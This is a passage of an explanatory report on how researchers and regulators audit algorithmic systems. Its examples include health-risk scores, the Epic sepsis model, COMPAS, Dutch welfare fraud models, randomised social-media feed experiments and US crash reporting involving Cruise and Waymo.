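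A platform can also stop an audit by technical means. During Mosnar and colleagues' study, TikTok banned five of their accounts, and it banned 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that they could not run the audit there. The researchers suspect that some of the bans were triggered by faulty proxy servers, which were meant to place the accounts in particular countries. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue after the American election, but TikTok strengthened its bot detection after 11 November 2024, and they could not collect any more data.

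## Comparing predictions with outcomes in health, justice and welfare

Testers with artificial accounts can find out how a system treats different people, but not whether its predictions come true. To check the predictions, researchers link the scores a system gave real people to what later happened to them, then count the errors and compare groups. They can do this in two ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. One is to check whether people with the same score had similar outcomes regardless of group. The other is to start from the outcome, for example by taking everyone who never reoffended and comparing how often the system had flagged people in each group.

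### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these software products at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the software's inputs and scores, the quantity it was predicting, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

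The hospital automatically selected patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and doctors' own prejudices. Whatever the reasons, a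 program that predicted cost accurately would rank Black patients below equally ill white patients. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers estimated the size of the effect with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. People often quote the 46.5% figure, which is a simulated result and not one from a working program.

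They also trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The last program was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the program that predicted total cost, so switching to it would have a drawback for an insurer that mainly wants to save money.

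The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for how ill someone is. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so the study may have underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The laboratory results help with this, but only for patients who had been tested. The study also adopts the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which may not be true of everyone.

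### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About seven in eight of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

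Researchers often summarise such a model's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random patient with the illness has a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests. One of the poor results came from *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which studied two county emergency departments. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other models also generally did worse, and varied more, in outside tests than in Epic's own.

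The sepsis model counted antibiotics among its warning signs, which was likely a weakness. A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new one flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

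Michigan was one of the four. At the 60% setting, the new version flagged about 19% of patients there, close to the old version's 18% in the 2021 test, but caught a far larger share of sepsis cases. This comparison is rough because the two tests defined sepsis differently. It also favors the new version. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the new version caught about 42% of cases.

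The new version of the sepsis model still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number, but most of the remaining alerts are false. Hospitals cannot safely copy each other's settings, because the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still had the old one.

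The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. They counted 5,832 sepsis cases under the definition that most researchers use (AUC 0.89), 3,881 under one for public health surveillance (AUC 0.85) and 2,366 under one for hospital quality reports (AUC 0.94). Although the AUC was highest under the quality-report definition, a larger share of the model's alerts were correct under the research definition, partly because more patients met it.

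A warning is most useful if it arrives before doctors act. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before anyone had ordered that test, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues ran a similar check, with the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures as the cutoff, and found only a small drop. Neither study can show whether the alerts saved lives.

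### COMPAS and the arithmetic of error rates

Some American courts use COMPAS, a risk score from the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

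Northpointe replied that the score had predictive parity, meaning that defendants it flagged reoffended about equally often whether they were Black or white. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sets of findings and showed that they were connected. Suppose that a share p of a group of N people reoffend. This is the group's base rate. If the tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, it correctly flags

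p × N × (1 − FNR)

people. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both.

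| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 325 | 260 |
| All people flagged | 542 | 433 |
| People wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The tool has the same PPV in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, yet someone who does not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool with the same PPV in both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal miss rates or both. The only exceptions are useless tools, such as one that flags nobody.

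The same formula explains the sepsis model's false alarms. At one setting that Dutta and colleagues tested, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. With a base rate of 2.9%, that implies a false positive rate of about 19%, which matches the rate they measured. When an illness is rare, even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real cases.

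In the Broward County data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. The actual ratio was nearly two, mainly because COMPAS caught a larger share of the Black reoffenders. The formula therefore makes some imbalance unavoidable, but not the specific imbalance that ProPublica found. The base rates are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off inconsistently and kept too many reoffenders in the data. This did not affect the false positive rates, which involve only people who did not reoffend.

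This evidence does not settle whether COMPAS was fair. A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but then a Black and a white defendant with the same score could be treated differently, and flagged white defendants would reoffend less often than flagged Black defendants. People's views of this trade-off will depend on whether they care more about protecting defendants who would not reoffend or about a score meaning the same thing for everyone.

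What happens to people with high scores also matters. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that sentences people with high scores to 12 months and everyone else to 6. With the false positive rates in the table, people who would not have reoffended serve on average almost a month longer if they belong to the first group. If a high score instead leads to extra help, as with a tool that American federal probation officers use, the people the tool misses have the most reason to complain.

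Auditors also have to choose which differences between groups to adjust for. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, written by an audit consultancy, gives the example of mortgage refusals. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average, which partly explains why they are refused more often. But mortgage payments have long counted towards credit scores, while rent has counted only since 2014, and only in some versions. The consultancy says that whether a lender may use the score to justify the gap is "a question of ethics and policy, not a math problem".

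### Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model ranked them by risk, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some only had to show documents, but others had inspectors in their homes. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on appearance.

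Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting access to Rotterdam's model. The city gave them the code and eventually the model, but refused to release the training data. It then sent them charts of the data in a web file, without noticing that the file also contained the underlying records, with names removed.

The journalists could therefore run the model on real cases and change one detail at a time. They made two copies of the records, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the female versions. It was 2.2 times as likely to flag people when the journalists set their Dutch to poor rather than good. In the unedited records, parents were overrepresented among the high scorers by a factor of 1.7, but the factor was 1.09 when the journalists changed only whether someone had a child. Parents'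 higher scores therefore came mostly from other things they tended to have in common, such as a past relationship.

These tests show what the model responded to, but not whether its predictions were right. Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations, so the journalists could not compare error rates between men and women or check whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often.

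The city's own evaluation suggests that the model was not very good for anyone. It was 50% better than random selection, and when Rotterdam did select people at random, about 21% had broken a rule, often by mistake. If "50% better" refers to the share of investigations that find something, about 32% of flagged people had broken a rule and the other 68% were investigated despite having broken none. DWP says the model it uses on benefit advances is about three times as effective as random selection.

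Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the model's variables four times and suspended the model after finding bias it could not remove. Outside auditors had also found, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The city's code contained a test for overrepresented groups, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

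Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to select new welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation, the model used only 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. When the city tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The developers then gave some cases more weight in training, and the gap shrank.

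In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications for a few months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it. The reversal may partly have been chance, because a short pilot gives imprecise error rates for each group. But new applicants may also have differed from the people the developers had used to tune the model, all of whom the city had already investigated. Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam checked the model against outcomes for each group before relying on it.

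### When outcomes go unrecorded

Scores can be compared with outcomes only if somebody records the outcomes, and the organisation that records them often also decides whose outcomes to look into. For example, a city finds fraud only among the people it investigates, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

In Rotterdam's training data, about half the people had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. Some had come to the city's attention through anonymous tips, and others through campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains how this can skew a model's scores. If tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and women are more often the subject of tips, the model will rate women as riskier even if they break the rules no more often than men. The data also included only 52 people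 under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important factor in the score, and younger people scored higher.

Testing a model against the same kind of records it was trained on can hide errors in those records. Suppose 40% of people in each of two districts commit an offence, but police catch 75% of offenders in one and 50% in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that rates the first district as riskier will look accurate, because the test data contain the same error as the training data. The recorded outcomes used to test COMPAS have this weakness too, since someone rated high-risk who reoffends without being caught counts as a false positive.

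An operator can avoid much of this by investigating some people at random, as Rotterdam did and DWP does. The results show how common fraud is among people the model would not have flagged, but more innocent people face an investigation.

Random selection is harder to justify for defendants, because it would mean releasing or jailing people by lot. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues instead used differences in leniency between judges. Suppose two judges get similar cases, and one releases 90% of defendants while the other releases 80%. Researchers know what happened to everyone the lenient judge released, so they can use a model to choose which of those people to detain until the release rate falls to 80%, then compare the resulting crime rate with the strict judge's. But they learn nothing about defendants whom even the lenient judge would not release.

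### When predictions change outcomes

A prediction can also affect the outcome that researchers later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires doctors to have ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient who would otherwise have had neither. If the patient also has a failing organ for a reason other than sepsis, the records will show a correct prediction of sepsis.

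Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of the predicted condition, and the useful alert counts as a false alarm. A model that worked perfectly could therefore score very poorly. In court, a high score may lead a judge to detain someone, which prevents them from reoffending for a while, but they may lose a job and become more likely to offend later.

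Wong and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version. That is somewhat reassuring, but extra false cases could have offset the real cases that were prevented. The hospitals had also been using the old version's alerts, so doctors' habits may have changed years earlier.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently. It produced scores every 15 minutes for more than five months, and doctors never saw them. A hospital can do this before it adopts a model, but once staff rely on the alerts, switching them off for a test may put patients at risk. A silent test also measures only the quality of the predictions. To find out whether alerts help patients, a hospital has to show them for a randomly chosen group of patients and withhold them for the rest.

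## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can test a recommender system the way a hospital would test alerts, by giving a random group of users the system's ranked feed and the rest an alternative.

Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the feed's effect from users' own choices. Suppose people on a ranked feed rate supporters of the opposing party at 20 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, rate them at 28. If the people on the ranked feed would have given a rating of 25 on a chronological one, the gap of 8 points has two parts:

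28 − 20 = (25 − 20) + (28 − 25)

The feed causes the first 5 points, and the other 3 reflect the kind of people who choose each feed. Nobody can observe the 25, because it describes a feed those people did not use. But if chance decides who gets which feed, the two groups would on average have given the same ratings on the same feed. The second bracket is then close to zero, and the remaining gap is the feed's effect.

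That effect is always relative to whatever the comparison group sees, and the platform has the most control over that.

### Twitter's control group

When Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed. Four years later a team led by Twitter staff, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which had nearly 2 million accounts active each day, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set of accounts:

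amplification = (share of the ranked group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1

Amplification of 100% means ranking doubled the audience. From April to August 2020 the researchers tracked tweets by legislators in seven countries. In six of them, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than the largest left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

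When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no link with party. Both results can be true, because politicians in the same party may reach some of the same people. Suppose two of them each reach 10 people on chronological feeds, with no overlap, and ranking doubles each one's audience to 20. Their party's total audience stays at 20 if they now reach the same people, but doubles to 40 if they reach different people. The claim that Twitter's ranking favoured the right therefore holds for parties' combined audiences but not for the typical politician.

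Ranking still affected the chronological group indirectly, because its members saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had found and passed on. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the groups more alike, so their figures are probably too low. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under test kept changing.

Hardly any other experiment has kept people off a ranked feed for four years. But the published study measured only what users saw, not whether their opinions changed.

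### Academics working with Meta

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta agreed to let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram jointly with its own researchers. One experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues detected no change in polarisation, knowledge of the news or turnout.

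Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The experiment had 23,377 participants and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Much of the content that replaced them came from sources with no clear leaning, so treated users did not see much more from the other side.

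The researchers chose eight measures of political attitudes in advance, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. None changed detectably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure. A shift of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

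Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it because they thought it unethical to risk polarising people. They point out that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good. They also could not measure how years of earlier Facebook use had affected their participants.

Meta could not block publication, the academics took no money from it, and they had the final say over the analysis and text. But Meta still had much influence over what they studied. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, praised the studies as rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

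### The dispute over emergency changes

Meta changed Facebook's ranking while the experiments were running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed used as the control.

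Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. Part of that gap may have come from measures that Meta later withdrew, so it may overstate how much Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

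A rough correction assumes that the emergency measures cut the untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment. The ordinary ranked feed would then have had 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78%, of the chronological feed's share, so ordinary ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by about 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election, or larger, because a surge of false stories after the vote may have hidden part of the drop. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

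Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, and that both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. It adds that an editor at *Science*, which published the paper, thought no correction was warranted but was concerned about how people would cite it before the next election.

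These replies address whether Meta interfered with the paper, but they leave open what the ordinary feed would have done. Outsiders cannot work that out, because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public. The objection is weaker against Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both of their groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures presumably affected both. But their result still comes from an unusual few months on Facebook.

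Bagchi and colleagues also point out that the rules required the academics to register their plans in advance but let the platform change the system under test without telling the public. A company that knew researchers were studying it could temporarily improve its feed. Bagchi and colleagues do not claim that Meta's motive was to influence the study.

### Experiments without the platform's help

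*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to rerank feeds on X without the company's involvement. The Decoder reports that the work later appeared in *Science*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

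In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment. After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feeds of the treated participants for a week. In one trial it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a separate trial it inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

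People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more hostile posts became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. The results are more convincing together because the trials had different participants and the effects went in opposite directions, as predicted.

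Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Nobody knows whether the change lasted. Short surveys inside the feed found that people who saw fewer hostile posts were also less angry and sad, but these differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics.

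*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own feed, whereas the previous experiment tested one that its researchers had designed. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could randomly assign people to one and pay them to stay on it. They recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the experiment, which lasted about seven weeks. Before it began, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning ranking on and turning it off.

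The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching ranking on. None of the changes from switching it off was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
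| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switching it on nor switching it off changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

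About 15% of participants admitted that they had not used their assigned feed most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues still analysed them as part of the group they had been assigned to. Dropping them would have undone the randomisation, because people who ignore instructions may differ from people who follow them. Including them probably makes the measured effects slightly too small.

Switching ranking off had no effect, and a small sample cannot explain this, because that part of the experiment had about three times as many people as the part that switched ranking on. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. X's ranking promoted conservative content and political activists, and users who switched it on began following more accounts of conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these activists' posts keep appearing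 after a user switches ranking off. In data from a smaller group of participants, the researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers randomly assigned who switched feeds, but people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have degrees. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who deliberately turn off a default setting may also differ in ways that no survey measured.

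### Why the results differ

The experiments' different results may partly reflect how they changed people's feeds. Guess, Nyhan and Gauthier and their colleagues all measured affective polarisation, and none of them detected a change. Only Piccardi and colleagues did, and they had changed what people saw much more precisely. Hostile posts initially made up 10.6% of their participants' feeds, and the extension removed nearly all of them from view. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and the effects on attitudes could have cancelled out.

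An experiment's results also depend on which outcome it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about news events, which people may not have thought about much. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such opinions shift faster than political identity.

Some of the difference may come from the platforms. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020, but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X in 2023. Milli and colleagues found in February 2023 that X's ranking amplified Elon Musk, the company's owner, far more than any other account. Like Gauthier and colleagues, they found that news organisations were much less prominent in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

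The 2020 experiments are also a poor guide to Facebook's current feed, which has changed since then. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes several rounds of changes that gave news and political content less prominence.

Other researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts, to compare using social media with not using it. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump slightly, but the effect missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that people who left in a 2022 French experiment felt slightly better but knew less about the news. These experiments measure the effect of the whole platform, including friends, groups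 and advertisements, so a regulator cannot use them to decide whether to change the ranking.

### From individuals to a society

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they can't detect effects of ranking that are equal in both groups. Suppose ranked feeds show angry posts to more people and politicians respond by becoming angrier. Users on chronological feeds see those politicians too, on social media and on television. An experiment could then find almost no difference between the groups even if ranking had made politics much nastier for everyone.

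People also influence each other. In a 2010 experiment with 61 million users, Facebook showed messages encouraging people to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the messages led about 60,000 people who saw them to vote, and another 280,000 through the influence of their friends. Comparing only the people who received the messages with those who did not would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes, which the researchers found by also comparing the friends of the two groups.

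The effect of feed ranking on a whole society could also be smaller than an experiment suggests, because if ranking helps one party, its opponents may change what they post until they benefit too.

Extrapolating from weeks to years is just as hard. Philine Widmer, one of Gauthier's co-authors, told PsyPost that the effects they found were small but had emerged after just seven weeks, while people have used ranked feeds for years. If the effects kept adding up at 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, X's users would move about 0.9 standard deviations to the right each year, which is not believable. Some effects fade, as the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment apparently did. Others may level off once users have found accounts they like, or last for years because users keep following those accounts.

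A platform could learn more about lasting effects on individuals by surveying a long-running control group like Twitter's. It would have to account for people who had left, since ranking affects how much people use the platform. To measure effects on a society, it would have to change the ranking for whole communities and compare them with others. Researchers cannot do this with a browser extension, and even a platform would struggle, because people have friends in other communities and whole countries share the same politicians and news.

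## Incident reports and continuous monitoring of vehicles and medical software

Regulators of cars and medical devices require companies to report certain kinds of harm soon after it happens, and they look for patterns in the reports. They do this because they cannot wait for a randomised experiment to find out that a product is hurting people. Some companies and hospitals also monitor their own systems, which can reveal a problem before anyone files a report.

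### How American crash reporting works

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, like the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system, like Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must pay attention the whole time.

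The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Without the half-minute window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The deadline depends on the harm and the kind of system:

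| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even if only from a news report it has not checked. A crash also counts if the automated car contributed to it without touching anything, for example by braking so sharply that two other cars collided. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

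NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Outsiders would need these details to work out why a car crashed.

Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and also covered Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. In December 2024, Engadget reported in *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* that the president-elect's advisers had recommended scrapping the order. NHTSA kept it for three more years from April 2025. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that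 fail to file them.

When reports suggest a defect, NHTSA can open an investigation, demand documents and video, and eventually order a recall. Most companies recall their products before NHTSA orders them to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates separately and can recommend changes but not enforce them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

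### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first reports to NHTSA did not mention it. Staff had planned to show regulators the video without explaining it, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described what was missing.

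California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. Losing the permits did much more damage, and California could take them away without first proving that Cruise had lied. NHTSA relied on the operator's account, as the Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt had. A report that covered only the first impact would have made the crash look like one that Cruise could hardly have avoided.

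### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. No crash resulted, so the order did not require Waymo to report these incidents. NHTSA opened its investigation that October after seeing a media report of a single case, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

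NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past it.

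Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, before the police had issued any citation for this fault. Engineers noticed that such cases were becoming more common and found the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. The recall was mostly a formality, since Waymo owned every car and had already changed the software, but it created a record of the defect and remedy that NHTSA could later check.

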